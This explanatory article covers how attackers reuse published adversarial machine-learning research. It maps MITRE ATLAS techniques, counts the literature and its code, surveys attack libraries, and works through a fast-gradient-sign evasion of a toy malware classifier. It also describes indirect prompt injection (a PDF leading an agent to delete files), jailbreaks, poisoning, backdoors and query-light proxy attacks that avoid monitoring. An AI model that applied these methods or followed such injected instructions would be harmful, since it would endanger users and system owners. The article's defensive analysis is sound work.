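# How attackers reuse published research on attacking AI models

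## What it means to start an attack from published research

Adversarial machine learning is the study of how people can deliberately make AI models fail and how developers can prevent it. Researchers in the field publish papers on successful attacks and often release the code. Someone who wants to attack a deployed model can therefore start by reading these papers and may not need to invent a new attack.

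Suppose a company deploys a malware classifier, a model that labels files as harmful or harmless. An attacker who wants to get a virus past it does not know how the company built the model. But published papers describe how to alter harmful files so that similar classifiers label them harmless, and some include programs to download. The attacker can start by trying these methods, though they may not work against this product.

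The scenario is an old one in the field. MITRE, an American non-profit research organisation, maintains ATLAS, a public catalogue of tactics, techniques and case studies of attacks on AI systems. Its *October 2021* release notes (MITRE ATLAS, 2021) already list a case study titled "Confusing Antimalware Neural Networks". The current edition (MITRE ATLAS, 2026) describes evading AI-based malware detection as a step towards an ordinary cyber attack.

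### Models, code and access

Malware classifiers from different firms form a *model class*, a group of models with a similar task, architecture or training, to which one attack may apply. Image classifiers form another class, and chat models another. The *target model* is the deployed model that the attacker wants to affect, in this case the company's own classifier. A published attack nearly always concerns some other model in the class, so the attacker relies on the two models being similar enough for the attack to work on the target. According to MITRE ATLAS, they often are, because organisations commonly take an open-source architecture and train it further on their own data, and because many products call the same large model through its developer's interface and so share its weaknesses.

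An *implementation* is working code for an attack that a paper describes. Without one, the attacker has to write the code from the paper's text. Some implementations cover a single paper, and others come in attack libraries, which are software packages that offer many published attacks through one interface.

An attacker's options with an implementation depend on their access to the model. *White-box access* means full knowledge of the model's internals: its architecture, its parameters (the numbers that training sets) and the categories it sorts inputs into. An attacker with this knowledge can calculate which changes to an input will most shift the model's answer. *Black-box access* means only the ability to send inputs and see outputs, usually through an interface the model's owner provides for other programs. Black-box attacks are generally less effective and take more queries, according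 to MITRE ATLAS, and the owner may be monitoring those queries. But because these attacks require far less access, they matter for commercial products whose internals are secret.

An attacker can partly get around this difficulty with a *proxy model*, a stand-in for the target to which the attacker has white-box access. The attacker may train one on data that resembles the victim's, build one from the target's answers to many queries, or download a pre-trained model that seems similar enough. The attacker then develops the attack on the proxy and tries it on the target. If it also works there, the attack is said to *transfer*. Work on the proxy happens offline, so the company in the example might see very few suspicious queries, or none, before the real attempt.

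### Four kinds of attack

*Evasion* means changing an input so that a model misjudges it, as with the altered virus. In attacks on image classifiers, the change is typically small enough that a person still recognises the picture. The ATLAS entry for evasion also covers deepfakes that get past a biometric check.

*Poisoning* happens earlier, while the model is still learning. The attacker adds, removes or relabels training examples so that the resulting model behaves as the attacker wants. This may make the model less accurate overall or give it a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that only certain inputs trigger. The effect can remain after the poisoned data is gone.

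*Model stealing* means copying a model's behaviour by querying it and training another model on the answers. An attacker may do this to avoid paying for each query, or to prepare for evasion by using the copy as a proxy model.

In *indirect prompt injection*, an attacker hides instructions in content that a language model reads, such as a web page or a document, to make the model act for the attacker. The user only has to ask an assistant to open the file. In October 2024, researchers at the security company HiddenLayer showed this with a PDF that led Anthropic's computer-use agent, a version of its Claude model that operates a computer, to run a command to delete the user's files.

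### How MITRE ATLAS describes the step

ATLAS sorts attackers' behaviour into tactics, which are aims such as reconnaissance or data theft, and techniques, which are ways of achieving them. The technique that concerns published attacks is "Search Open AI Vulnerability Analysis" (AML.T0001). It belongs to the reconnaissance tactic and has been in the catalogue since May 2021. In an earlier edition of MITRE's data, it has a longer name, "Search for Publicly Available Adversarial Vulnerability Analysis", and an almost identical definition.

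In that definition, the adversary first chooses a target, then searches for existing work on "this class of models". The search covers papers that detail successful attacks and code for those attacks. The adversary may then obtain an existing implementation or, if necessary, develop an attack.

In practice, attackers do not always choose a victim before choosing an attack. Elsewhere in the catalogue, MITRE allows for adversaries who first find a weakness in a widely used model and then pick out applications built on it. This may be the more natural route for someone who starts from a paper, since they have an attack before they have a victim.

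Three other techniques are related to AML.T0001. The closest in name, "Search Open Technical Databases", involves searching for information about the victim. Its earlier title, "Search for Victim's Publicly Available Research Materials", made the difference clearer. An adversary reads the victim's papers, preprints and engineering blogs to learn where the organisation uses AI and which architectures it uses. In the malware example, the company's engineers might name the type of network behind the classifier in a blog post. The attacker would then know which attack research to read and what kind of proxy model to build.

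The remaining two techniques concern what the attacker does with the results. ATLAS places both under "resource development", MITRE's tactic for acquiring or making tools. "Adversarial AI Attack Implementations" means obtaining existing code. "Adversarial AI Attacks" means developing an attack, but much of this development still reuses published research. The adversary may start from an existing library, implement an idea from a research paper, or build a custom attack for the victim's model.

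| ATLAS technique | What the adversary does | Tactic | Maturity label, release 2026.07 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search Open Technical Databases (AML.T0000) | Reads about the victim's use of AI | Reconnaissance | Demonstrated |
| Search Open AI Vulnerability Analysis (AML.T0001) | Looks for known attacks on the target's model class | Reconnaissance | Demonstrated |
| Adversarial AI Attack Implementations (AML.T0016.000) | Obtains existing attack code | Resource development | Realized |
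| Adversarial AI Attacks (AML.T0017.000) | Writes or adapts an attack | Resource development | Demonstrated |

### What the maturity labels claim

The labels in the last column come from the "technique maturity" field that MITRE added to its data in September 2025. MITRE ATLAS's *Updates* (2025) defines this field as the level of evidence behind a technique's use. "Feasible" means the technique has worked in a research or academic setting. "Demonstrated" means it has been effective in a red-team exercise, where specialists play the attacker, or in a demonstration on a realistic AI system. "Realized" means a real attacker has used it in an actual incident.

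Other websites republish these labels, sometimes with looser explanations. One anonymous copy, insidejob's *Search Open AI Vulnerability Analysis*, explains "Demonstrated" as shown in research or controlled environments, which makes it hard to distinguish from "Feasible". The labels themselves match MITRE's data for release 2026.07, which marks the search for published attacks as "Demonstrated" and the use of existing implementations as "Realized".

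Real attackers probably read the research as well as download attack code, since an attacker who obtained an implementation presumably looked for one first. The difference between this pair probably reflects what investigators can see. They may recover a tool or recognise its effects, but reading a paper leaves no mark on the victim's systems. MITRE's companion catalogue of defences offers a little support for this. MITRE D3FEND's *Search Open AI Vulnerability Analysis* links the technique to no digital artifact, meaning no file, log or message that a defender could examine. But the page for attack implementations, *Adversarial AI Attack Implementations*, has the same blank and the same invitation to contribute, so the blank may only mean that nobody has filled it in yet.

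The label "realized" is also weaker than it sounds. Its definition requires only one incident, so it doesn't indicate frequency, and the attack doesn't have to succeed. ATLAS classifies a 2025 malware prototype as an incident, although its hidden prompt, apparently aimed at AI-based malware detectors, did not work on the models that the security firm Check Point tested.

MITRE's definition of attack implementations lists three research libraries, CleverHans, the Adversarial Robustness Toolbox and Foolbox, as software that an adversary could repurpose for attacks. It also covers tools that were not designed for attacking AI. An incident involving a general-purpose tool could therefore justify the label "Realized", so the label does not by itself establish that a criminal has run a researcher's code.

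The labels become more informative lower down the catalogue. Evasion as a whole is "Realized", and so is altering inputs manually by trial and error. White-box optimisation, black-box optimisation and transfer from a proxy model are only "Demonstrated". On this record, there is better evidence that attackers use manual methods than that they use the mathematical methods researchers write up. Prompt injection is similarly split, with the general technique and its direct form labelled "Realized" and the indirect form "Demonstrated".

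The evidence for all of this comes from a modest number of cases. In September 2025 ATLAS held 33 case studies for 66 techniques and 46 sub-techniques, and some of the cases were exercises by researchers. The evidence is growing. Cunningham and Dotter (2026), in *MITRE ATLAS Grows through Collaboration with CTID and Industry*, report more than 20 new case studies from one phase of a joint project with companies, and a move to monthly releases. They also describe a new filter that separates emerging threats from mature ones by label. A defender who set it to show only "Realized" techniques would not see AML.T0001, although the attacker may well have used that technique to find the code.

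### Public, runnable, in use

Much confusion about published attacks comes from treating three separate questions as one: whether an attack is public, whether an attacker can run it, and whether anyone uses it.

An attack is public once a paper, preprint or blog post describes it. This is the easiest of the three to establish, but a published attack may not work on other models. A paper might report success against a model that the researchers trained themselves, with white-box access that no outsider has to a commercial product.

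Whether someone can run the attack depends on code, access and resources. Conference papers often give enough detail for a reader to reproduce the method, though MITRE rates implementing an attack from a paper as only "Feasible". Released code removes most of the work, but it does not provide access to the target's parameters or the computing power that some attacks need. Code that works on the model in the paper may also fail on the target, and an attacker without a suitable proxy model may not be able to use it at all.

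*Operational use* means using an attack against a real system for a goal other than research or testing. Researchers also attack real systems, so the same code can be used for research or operationally, depending on the attacker's goal. In January 2026 a security researcher published a poisoned add-on for ClawdBot, a personal AI assistant now called OpenClaw, and 16 people downloaded and ran it within eight hours. The researcher used his access only to warn them, so ATLAS lists the case as an exercise.

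Each of these questions has to be answered separately. A public attack may have no working code, working code may sit unused for years, and attackers may use a method that no researcher has published. The ATLAS labels don't answer these questions for a particular paper, because they apply to techniques rather than individual papers. The "Realized" label on evasion means that someone has tried to evade a model in a real attack, but it does not show that any particular evasion paper played a part. To show that, an investigator would have to match the method or code used in an incident to a publication.

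The public record of incidents is also incomplete, partly by design. MITRE's Center for Threat-Informed Defense (MITRE CTID, 2024) set up a scheme in which trusted contributors exchange protected and anonymised data on real AI incidents. This protection gives companies more reason to report attacks, but it also keeps some cases out of public view. If a published attack has no known operational use, attackers may not have used it, or victims may have failed to notice it or reported it only in private.

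## How large the public attack literature is and how it maps to a target

The best-known count of this literature is a list by Nicholas Carlini, a computer security researcher, of papers on adversarial examples, the altered inputs that attackers use for evasion. In a reading guide last updated in November 2019, Carlini (2018) put the full list at more than 1,000 papers. It had 13,697 by September 2025, when the updates stopped.

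A research group at Waseda University now continues the list. According to the university's *New pages*, the group's software collects new papers every week from arXiv, the preprint server where most AI researchers post their work. The group had added 2,806 papers by 1 September 2026, or about eight a day, bringing the total to roughly 16,500.

### What the count includes

At eight papers a day, the Waseda group leaves the selection to a classifier it trained on Carlini's entries. The classifier uses TF-IDF, a formula that gives a word more weight if it is frequent in one text and rare in others, so "perturbation" would probably count for more than "model". A logistic regression, a simple statistical model, then combines the weights into a score between 0 and 100%. Papers that score 40% or more go on the list.

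Waseda University reports an AUC of 0.998 for this classifier on examples held back from training. This means that, among those examples, a randomly chosen paper that belongs on the list has a 99.8% chance of scoring higher than a randomly chosen one that doesn't. AUC doesn't measure what share of the papers above the 40% line belong on the list. Most papers on arXiv concern other subjects, so even a small error rate can add a noticeable number of irrelevant ones.

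The 226 papers for August 2026 include some odd ones, such as a paper on detecting SQL injection, an old attack on web databases, which scores 73%, and one on using quantum machine learning to detect attacks on power systems, which scores 67%. The list also includes surveys, benchmarks, pure theory and many defences. Judging by their titles, only two of the first ten entries present just an attack.

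The defences are included deliberately, since Carlini's reading guide also covers both attacks and defences. Peter Lorenz keeps a similarly broad list by hand, *Adversrial Examples (Related Work)*, and accepts any paper that focuses on adversarial examples or uses them extensively.

In *AI Security Research Should Better Incentivize Defense Research*, Zhang (2026) sorted the works cited in 16 overview papers on AI security and found 644 on attacks and 518 on defences. If the 16,500 papers in the two lists have the same mix, about 9,000 describe attacks, and fewer once surveys and benchmarks are removed. This estimate is rough because the overview papers cover much more than adversarial examples.

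The number of distinct attacks is smaller still. Iyer, Jamshidi and colleagues (2026), in *Talk is (Not) Cheap*, used a language model to extract the attacks named in 932 papers on large language models. They collected 6,366 mentions and merged the duplicates, which left 2,521 attacks. One of these, GCG, automatically searches for text that makes a chat model answer requests it would otherwise refuse. It appears under 29 names in 376 papers. The extraction missed 9 of 85 attacks in a spot check, but extraction errors are unlikely to explain this much repetition. A defender who has tested a model against GCG may already have dealt with the main threat in dozens of papers.

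The literature on some model classes is much smaller. *Insights on Adversarial Attacks for Tabular Machine Learning*, a 2025 review of attacks on models that work on tables of data, covers 53 papers. *Security of Foundation-Model-Powered Embodied Agents*, a 2026 survey of robots and other physical agents built on large AI models, lists 58 attacks. That field is growing fast. Five of the attacks are from 2024, 21 from 2025 and 30 from the first seven and a half months of 2026.

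### Conference papers

Conference papers give a stricter count than preprints, which need no peer review. *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients* (Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues, 2023) reviews the 1,549 papers that the four leading security conferences accepted from 2019 to 2021. Of these, 88 (about 6%) concerned adversarial machine learning, and 78 of those considered only deep learning, which uses neural networks with many layers.

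These figures predate ChatGPT, and later counts cover different sets of papers. *Chasing Shadows* (Evertz, Risse and colleagues, 2025) found 72 papers centred on large language models at the same four conferences and four software engineering conferences in 2023 and 2024. Roughly half study the security and safety of the models, and the rest use them for security work, such as finding software bugs.

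More recent statistics from NDSS, one of the four security conferences, show 1,311 valid submissions for 2025, up from 694 the year before. *NDSS'25 Statistics* (Okhravi and Pöpper, 2025) ranks AI security as the largest topic among both accepted and rejected papers, but the slides give no number for it. Its share is probably well above the old 6%. The growth in submissions has other causes too. Pöpper suggests that a higher place in Chinese conference rankings brought in many of the new papers (NDSS Symposium, *NDSS'25 Insights*, 2025).

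### How indexes sort the work

Someone with a particular target needs more than a list in date order. Preprint servers sort papers by subject and date and let readers search titles and abstracts, but they have no field for the access an attack needs or for its goal. Specialist lists sometimes add an attribute. For example, the Waseda group's second list, which covers AI-driven physical systems and goes back to 2013, sorts papers by platform, such as cars, drones or robots.

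Surveys record much more, because their authors read each paper. *A Taxonomy of System-Level Attacks on Deep Learning Models in Autonomous Vehicles* (2024) describes an earlier survey of 53 papers on autonomous driving, which sorts attacks by target component, attacker's goal, attack vector and knowledge required. A reader can use those attributes to rule out most of the papers without opening them. However, a survey starts to go out of date as soon as its authors stop collecting papers.

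Vulnerability databases let a reader look up attacks by the model they target. Iyer and colleagues took the papers they studied from one of these, the Promptfoo LLM Security Database, which covers 803 language models and sorts entries by type of attack, attack surface and context. The database has no published rule for which papers it includes.

Benchmarks are sets of test cases with a common scoring method, so they cover attacks that people can run and compare, but they leave large gaps. Iyer and colleagues sorted attacks on language models into a grid of 24 cells, based on four attacker goals and six techniques, and found that three major benchmarks together cover at most six cells. HarmBench tests whether a model can be made to produce harmful output, while InjecAgent and AgentDojo test indirect prompt injection against AI agents. These three benchmarks and three others do not test attacks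 that make a service slow or expensive, although one published attack of this kind increased the amount of text a model had to process or produce 46-fold.

Incident databases record harm that has already happened, and they are a poor way to find the research behind it. Apruzzese and colleagues searched the AI Incident Database and found no case they could trace to adversarial examples. With any index, readers usually have to check separately whether a paper's code is available, because only half of the papers in the conference survey had public code.

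### What a match requires

A paper matches a target if the attack suits the target's task, data and architecture, and the attacker has the access the paper assumes. *FRAME* (Shapira, Shigol and Shabtai, 2025) presents a tool that makes this comparison for defenders. The owner of a system fills in a questionnaire about what the model does, what data it processes, its architecture and how easily a particular kind of attacker could reach its inputs. The tool then retrieves records of comparable attacks from a dataset of published results and uses their success rates to rank the risks. The team tried it on six systems and reports that its rankings agreed closely with those of experts.

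The target model's task and data rule out many published attacks. For example, an attack that changes the pixels of a photograph can't be used directly against a model that reads bank transactions. The model's architecture matters most for attacks that exploit a particular design, such as the way a language model processes text.

Access is often the hardest condition for an attacker to meet. For *Towards More Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security* (2023), Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues asked 271 people who work with AI in industry what access outsiders had to their systems. In 32.8% of cases outsiders could send inputs and see outputs, and in 25.1% they had no access. The conditions for black-box evasion held in 34.6% of cases, and those for white-box evasion in 4.1%.

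Grosse and colleagues also compared eleven black-box evasion papers and found that the attacks in eight of them needed between 100 and 1,000 queries. Only 4.8% of the practitioners reported a limit in that range. The mismatch is smaller than this makes it seem, because an attack that needs 500 queries also works on a system with no limit, and about 29% of the systems allowed at least 100 queries. The survey dates from 2023, and the team didn't send the questionnaire to people who said they worked only with services like ChatGPT. It therefore provides little evidence about the many products that now depend on another company's language model.

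Matching an attack to the model alone can still mislead, because a model is usually one component of a larger system, as *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (2025) points out. The system may also include input filters, query limits, fixed rules and human reviewers, any of which may stop an attack that fools the model. Other parts of the system can help the attacker. A language model that can send email is a more useful target for prompt injection than one that can only write text.

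### What organisations reveal and what stays hidden

Besides papers and engineering blogs, organisations publish documentation describing a product's inputs, outputs and request limits. The most useful detail for matching attacks to a product may be the name of its base model. In the survey by Grosse and colleagues, 48.1% of practitioners took a third-party model and trained it further. If a company names that model, readers can look for attacks that researchers have already tested on it.

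Developers usually keep training data hidden. Evertz and colleagues cite GPT-4, for which OpenAI disclosed only that the data came from licensed, created and public sources. The exact version of a model is also often unclear. Developers update models without changing their names, so the version tested in a paper can differ from the one in a product. In tests by Evertz and colleagues, the version affected how well a model resisted jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model to ignore its safety training. Quantisation, which means storing a model's parameters less precisely to save memory, also affected resistance. A paper's result may therefore not hold for a product, even when the model names match.

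Apruzzese and colleagues call some systems "invisible" because users never see the model's output and may not know that a model is involved.

### A spam filter as an example

Apruzzese and colleagues outline Facebook's spam detection system, which is a convenient case for trying this mapping from the defender's side. The system has several layers, each with a mix of machine learning and other techniques. The first layers are meant to stop large-scale attacks, such as those that send many queries. The system uses deep learning mainly in the last layer, which few events reach. The final decision draws on several layers and comes after a delay. The table applies this description to the literature.

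| What the description reveals | Papers that a defender can set aside | Papers that remain |
|---|---|---|
| The task is to detect spam | Attacks on driving systems, speech recognition or image generation | Attacks on spam filters and similar detectors |
| Outsiders can post content but cannot see inside the models | Attacks that need the target's parameters | Black-box attacks, and attacks prepared on a proxy model |
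| The first layers block activity at scale, and the answer is delayed | Attacks that need thousands of quick answers | Attacks that need few queries or none |
| Many components are not deep learning | None, but attacks on neural networks apply to only part of the system | Attacks on simpler models, and ways around fixed rules |

Delayed feedback rules out many papers, because many black-box attacks involve repeatedly making a small change to an input and checking the response, which requires quick, clear feedback. A spammer whose post disappears an hour later can't tell which layer of defense caught it, or which of several changes led to its removal.

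Whether the poisoning papers apply is harder to judge. If the system learns from posts that users report as spam, a group of attackers could influence its training by filing false reports. The description does not cover whether the system learns this way, so an outsider would have to guess. The defender knows and can keep or discard the poisoning papers accordingly.

A defender can use this kind of filtering to decide which papers to read first. The papers it filters out are not necessarily harmless, because an attacker may borrow an idea from a paper whose original attack would fail. The description is also a few years old, and Facebook may have changed the system since.

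### What the record leaves out

Researchers rarely publish failed attacks, so the published success rates come from a favourable selection, and nobody knows how many attacks were tried and abandoned. Zhang argues that the standards of proof add to this bias. An attack paper can succeed by breaking one version of one model, whereas a defence has to hold up across many models and against attackers who adapt to it. Researchers can also choose conditions that suit the attack. For example, attacks that reconstruct private training data from the updates a model computes during training often work best when each update comes from a single example, which is unusual in practice.

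The ratio of attack papers to defence papers in Zhang's sample varies by type of conference. The sample includes 189 attack papers and 90 defence papers from security conferences, a ratio of 2.1 to 1. For AI conferences, the ratio is 1.12 to 1. The sample contains only work cited in overview papers, so it may overstate or understate the gap in the literature as a whole. In the survey of physical agents, defences slightly outnumber attacks, by 61 to 58.

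The published literature mostly omits companies' own defences, because companies have little reason to disclose the details. Outsiders who get past those defences have a strong incentive to publish, so a system can look more vulnerable in the literature than it is. Tools such as FRAME can overstate risk for the same reason, since they estimate it from published success rates.

The literature also covers some kinds of model much more than others. In the older conference survey, 89% of the papers on adversarial machine learning considered only deep learning, yet the Facebook system relies on other methods for much of its work. Banks and insurers often use models that work on tables of data, the subject of the review with only 53 papers. If a bank finds few published attacks on a model like its own, the most likely reason is that few researchers have looked for them.

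Most published attacks on language models try to get the model to produce forbidden output. In the second half of 2023, these made up 92% of the distinct attacks that Iyer and colleagues identified. By the first half of 2026, their share had fallen to 74%, while the share of attacks that take over a model's tools or the system around it rose from 5% to 16%. A company that deploys an AI agent will find more relevant research than it would have three years ago.

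## Published code and attack libraries

A paper that matches a target is far more useful to an attacker if it comes with code. Researchers release attack code partly so that others can reproduce their results and build on them in later research, according to the ATLAS text reproduced in MITRE D3FEND.

Researchers also publish attack code so that methods can be compared. Researchers with a new attack have to show that it beats the old ones, and those with a new defence have to test it against the best attacks available. If every team wrote its own version of an attack, a defence could look strong only because the team had programmed the attack badly. Apruzzese and colleagues add that peer reviewers miss errors in experiments, which later researchers can find and correct if they have the code.

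Conferences also press authors to release code. NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, has authors state on a checklist whether their paper comes with code and the exact commands for reproducing its main results. Reviewers can't reject a paper just for lacking code unless the code is central to the contribution, but many authors provide it anyway. *AdvAD* (2025), which presents an attack meant to be invisible to people, comes with code, a list of the software it needs, instructions for preparing the data and the commands to run.

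USENIX Security, one of the four leading security conferences, has a stricter policy for 2026. It requires authors to share their materials by default and rejects papers whose authors withhold them without a satisfactory reason. Ethical concerns can be such a reason, and USENIX gives the example of a zero-day exploit, which is code that uses a flaw nobody has fixed yet. Authors can also put sensitive material in a repository with restricted access. Researchers can therefore still withhold the code for a dangerous attack, but they have to justify this to the reviewers.

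### How often papers come with code

Half of the adversarial machine learning papers in the 2019–2021 conference survey had public code. *Get in Researchers; We're Measuring Reproducibility* (Olszewski, Lu and colleagues, 2023) found code for 40% of 744 papers from the same four conferences between 2013 and 2022. That study included any paper whose authors trained a model, so many of the papers don't describe attacks on AI.

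More recent counts cover all of security research. Vansteenhuyse, Bols and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Those Who Share Are Lost*, used software to find links to code and data in almost 9,000 papers published since 2000. Sharing rose steadily over that period but varied widely between subfields. Rani (2026), in *Beyond Reproducibility*, started with records of 2,268 papers from 2023 to 2025 and obtained code for 1,388 (61%). The records come from a database of research artifacts (the code, data and other materials behind a paper), which may over-represent papers that share their materials, so the true rate could be lower. The rate for attack papers could also be higher or lower than the average.

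Stricter rules seem to have increased the amount of public code more than the amount of tested code. According to the statistics page *USENIX Security*, that conference had 142 artifacts marked as available in 2024 and 394 in 2025, when sharing was mandatory. Evaluators confirmed that 126 of the 2024 artifacts and 204 of the 2025 artifacts worked. This check is optional, so the other 190 from 2025 may still work, but a person who downloads one has no independent evidence that it runs.

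### What an attack library standardises

Code released with a single paper is usually written for the model in that paper. An attack library separates the attack from the model by having the user wrap the model in a standard interface with a few basic operations, such as returning the model's prediction for an input. For white-box attacks, the interface also returns the gradient, which indicates how the output would change if each part of the input changed slightly. All the attacks in the library use these operations and take similar settings, such as the largest change they may make to the input. A tester can then switch attacks or models with few changes to the code.

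ATLAS names three libraries, CleverHans, Foolbox and the Adversarial Robustness Toolbox (ART), which all date from 2016 or 2017. ART is the broadest and includes defences as well as attacks. IBM Research's *A Unified Framework for Generative AI Safety* lists ART's support for neural network software and for packages such as XGBoost, which builds models from decision trees. Support for such packages matters to banks and other organisations whose models work on tables of data.

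*Sustainability of Open-Source Machine Learning Robustness Assessment Tools* (Owotogbe, Kumara and colleagues, 2026) examined 28 such tools on GitHub. The table gives the paper's figures for five of them. The paper counts a tool as active if its main version received at least one change in the 180 days before 21 January 2026.

| Tool | First change | Latest change | Attacks | Defences | Status in January 2026 |
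|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CleverHans | 2016 | 2023 | 18 | 1 | Inactive |
| Foolbox | 2017 | 2024 | 55 | 0 | Inactive |
| ART | 2017 | 2025 | 74 | 37 | Active |
| SecML Malware | 2019 | 2025 | 15 | 0 | Active |
| Counterfit | 2021 | 2025 | 82 | 0 | Inactive |

Evasion makes up 89% of the attack types these 28 tools support, and only three of the tools are for large language models. The team took its search terms from eleven older toolboxes, so it probably missed some newer tools for attacking chat models and agents. Still, attackers can choose from many ready-made methods against image classifiers, but for poisoning they will more often depend on code from individual papers.

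### Counterfit and Arsenal

Using CleverHans or ART takes some knowledge of machine learning, which many security testers don't have. Microsoft released Counterfit in May 2021 to help them. It automates the use of existing attack libraries, so its 82 attacks probably overlap heavily with those available elsewhere. Testers choose a target and an attack by name from a command line. Redmond Channel Partner (2021) compared Counterfit to Metasploit, a widely used collection of ready-made attacks on ordinary software, and reported that Microsoft used Counterfit against its own AI systems in production.

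Microsoft's page for the *Counterfit* tool lists most of the text attacks under the surname of a published paper's author and the year. It also sorts the attacks by data type (text, images or tables).

Arsenal, which Microsoft and MITRE announced in March 2023, is a plug-in that connects Counterfit to CALDERA, MITRE's platform for imitating the behaviour of particular attackers on a network. According to MITRE (2023), security staff can use Arsenal to emulate attacks on systems that contain machine learning "without having a deep background" in the subject. MITRE's Charles Clancy argued that other automated tools were better suited to studying weaknesses inside a model than the threats it faces as part of a company's network. At launch, Arsenal had a limited number of attacker profiles.

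Anything that makes an attack easier for people with little expertise helps criminals as well as testers. But it only helps them run the attack, and they still need access to the target.

### Which tools are still maintained

Of the 28 tools that Owotogbe and colleagues examined, 5 were active, 22 were inactive and 1 was archived. The active ones include ART and SecML Malware, a library for testing malware classifiers. Even a popular tool can be out of date. CleverHans has more than 6,400 GitHub stars (similar to bookmarks), the most of any tool in the study, but it was last changed in 2023.

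The team estimates that half of such projects become inactive within about 3.4 years of their first change, and that about 30% are still active after five years. Researchers may be moving on once they have published the paper or spent the grant. ART has had more institutional support than most. IBM handed it to a foundation within the Linux Foundation in 2020, and 109 people have contributed to it.

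Even ART's development may have slowed. OpenTrain, an automated index of research code, recorded on 9 June 2026 that ART's last update was 180 days old, the limit for counting a project as active.

"Inactive" code can still be usable, because the mathematics of an attack from 2017 hasn't changed and the code may still run in an old software environment. Maintenance can also remove attacks. When ART's developers dropped support for two ageing machine learning frameworks in version 1.20.0, they removed the attacks that existed only for those frameworks, according to NewReleases' *ART 1.20.0*. Anyone who needs one of those attacks has to use an older version.

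### The fast gradient sign method

The simplest well-known attack in these libraries is the fast gradient sign method, which Ian Goodfellow and two colleagues published in 2014. It is a quick way of solving a more general problem. Demetrio, Biggio and Roli (2022), in *Practical Attacks on Machine Learning*, write that problem as finding the change δ to an input x that maximises

L(x + δ, y; θ), where the size of δ is at most ε.

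Here y is the correct label, θ stands for the model's parameters, and L is the loss, a number that is low when the model gives the right answer. The limit ε keeps the change small. The fast gradient sign method applies this limit to each feature separately (a feature is one of the numbers that describe the input, such as the brightness of a pixel) and takes a single step:

x′ = x + ε · sign(∇L)

The gradient ∇L has one entry per feature. The entry is positive if raising that feature increases the loss and negative if raising it reduces the loss. The method keeps only the sign of each entry and moves the feature by the full amount ε in the direction that increases the loss.

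To see why this works, suppose a toy malware classifier describes each file with 100 features, multiplies each feature by a weight, and adds up the results to get a score. It labels a file harmful if the score is above zero. Every weight is either +0.1 or −0.1. The attacker's file scores 0.4, so the classifier correctly labels it harmful.

The attacker may change each feature by 0.05. They lower features with a positive weight and raise those with a negative weight, so each change lowers the score by 0.05 × 0.1 = 0.005. Across 100 features, the score falls by 0.5, from 0.4 to −0.1, and the classifier now labels the file harmless.

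Each change has little effect alone, but they all move the score in the same direction. If the model had only 10 such features, the score would fall by just 0.05 and the label would stay the same. An image has many thousands of pixels, so changes too small for a person to notice can add up to a large effect.

The attacker also has to know which way to move each feature. If they picked the directions at random, most of the changes would cancel out, and the score would typically move up or down by about 0.05, a tenth of the effect of choosing them correctly. An attacker with white-box access can read the directions from the signs of the weights, but others have to estimate them from the model's answers or calculate them on a proxy model.

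In a linear model like this one, the gradient's signs are the same for every harmful file, but in a neural network they can change with the input, so one large step may overshoot or go the wrong way. Stronger attacks take many small steps and recalculate the gradient after each one.

### Why released code often doesn't run

An attack this simple takes a few lines to write, but most published attacks are more complicated, and getting someone else's code to work can be difficult. Olszewski and colleagues spent up to an hour setting up and debugging each project whose code they found, and 56% of the projects never ran, so only about 18% of the 744 papers had working public code. *Supporting Artifact Evaluation with LLMs* (2026) summarizes the study's other findings: 20% of the tested repositories produced the published results, and only 57% had a file with instructions.

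Outdated dependencies are a common reason research code stops working, because a new version of a software package can break code that relies on it. Carlini, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *AutoAdvExBench*, tried to run the code from 211 papers on defences against adversarial examples. They got the code from 46 papers to work, and spent a few hours on many of the others without success. Most of the failures came from outdated libraries or missing documentation. The team stresses that this doesn't make the papers wrong, since in many cases it couldn't recreate the right software environment. Attack code presumably ages similarly, because researchers write it with the same packages.

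Published code can stop working within months. *Even Verified Cybersecurity Research Artifacts Can Be Hard to Reuse* (Ballon, August 2026), a news article, describes an attempt by University of Southern California researchers to reuse 97 security artifacts. Independent evaluators had already used all of them to reproduce the papers' results. The researchers got 43 running within an hour and considered only 23 easy to reuse. Some of the others needed special hardware or software, and about 12% of the 97 were incomplete or had disappeared. Three stopped working within four months of their evaluation.

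Missing settings cause less obvious problems, because the code may still run but give poor results. *Research Methodologies for Cybersecurity in Enterprise Environments* (2026) recommends that authors release the exact package versions, how they divided their data, and the random seeds, which are the starting values for any random choices. An attacker also needs to know the scale of the data. In the toy example, the attacker changes each feature by 0.05, which is a visible but modest change to an image whose pixels run from 0 to 1. If the target's pixels run from 0 to 255, the same setting does almost nothing, and the attacker would need 12.75 to get the same effect. Someone who doesn't notice the difference in scale could easily conclude that the attack has failed.

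Other code works only with the data from the paper. It may require images of a certain size or a fixed number of categories, and the authors may have chosen the attack's settings for that dataset alone. Jelena Mirkovic, who took part in the study of 97 artifacts, told Ballon that running the original code on the original data is much easier than changing the code or using other data. An attacker nearly always has to make such changes, because the target is rarely the model from the paper. Some projects include the training code but not the trained model, and Olszewski and colleagues found that training could take months of computing time.

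These failure rates overstate how much bad code protects defenders. An hour per paper is a reasonable limit for a study of hundreds of papers, but a motivated attacker can spend a week on one, and AI agents can now do some of the repair work. The attacker also needs to get only one suitable attack running.

Running published research code carries risks for testers as well as attackers, because conference evaluators check whether the code works but don't review its safety. Rani scanned the 1,388 projects for insecure programming and judged 44.8% of the reviewed warnings relevant to security. The most widespread type of warning, found in 611 projects, was for code that loads saved data without checking it, which can let a doctored file run commands on the user's computer.

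### Changes that a real file can't contain

An attack can run without errors and still produce a useless result. The fast gradient sign method treats an input as a list of numbers that can each vary freely. This is nearly true of pixels, but one feature of a malware classifier might record whether a program calls a certain Windows function, and its only possible values are 0 and 1. The method can change that value by 0.05, but no real program would match the result.

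Researchers describe this as the difference between feature space, where the model's numbers are, and problem space, where the actual files are. To use the attack, someone has to build a real file that has the altered features and still does its job. If a virus needs a function to steal passwords, the attacker can't remove it, even if that would lower the score. In the toy example, the attacker has to be able to change at least 80 of the 100 features. Changing only 79 lowers the score by 0.395, which leaves it just above zero, so the classifier still labels the file harmful.

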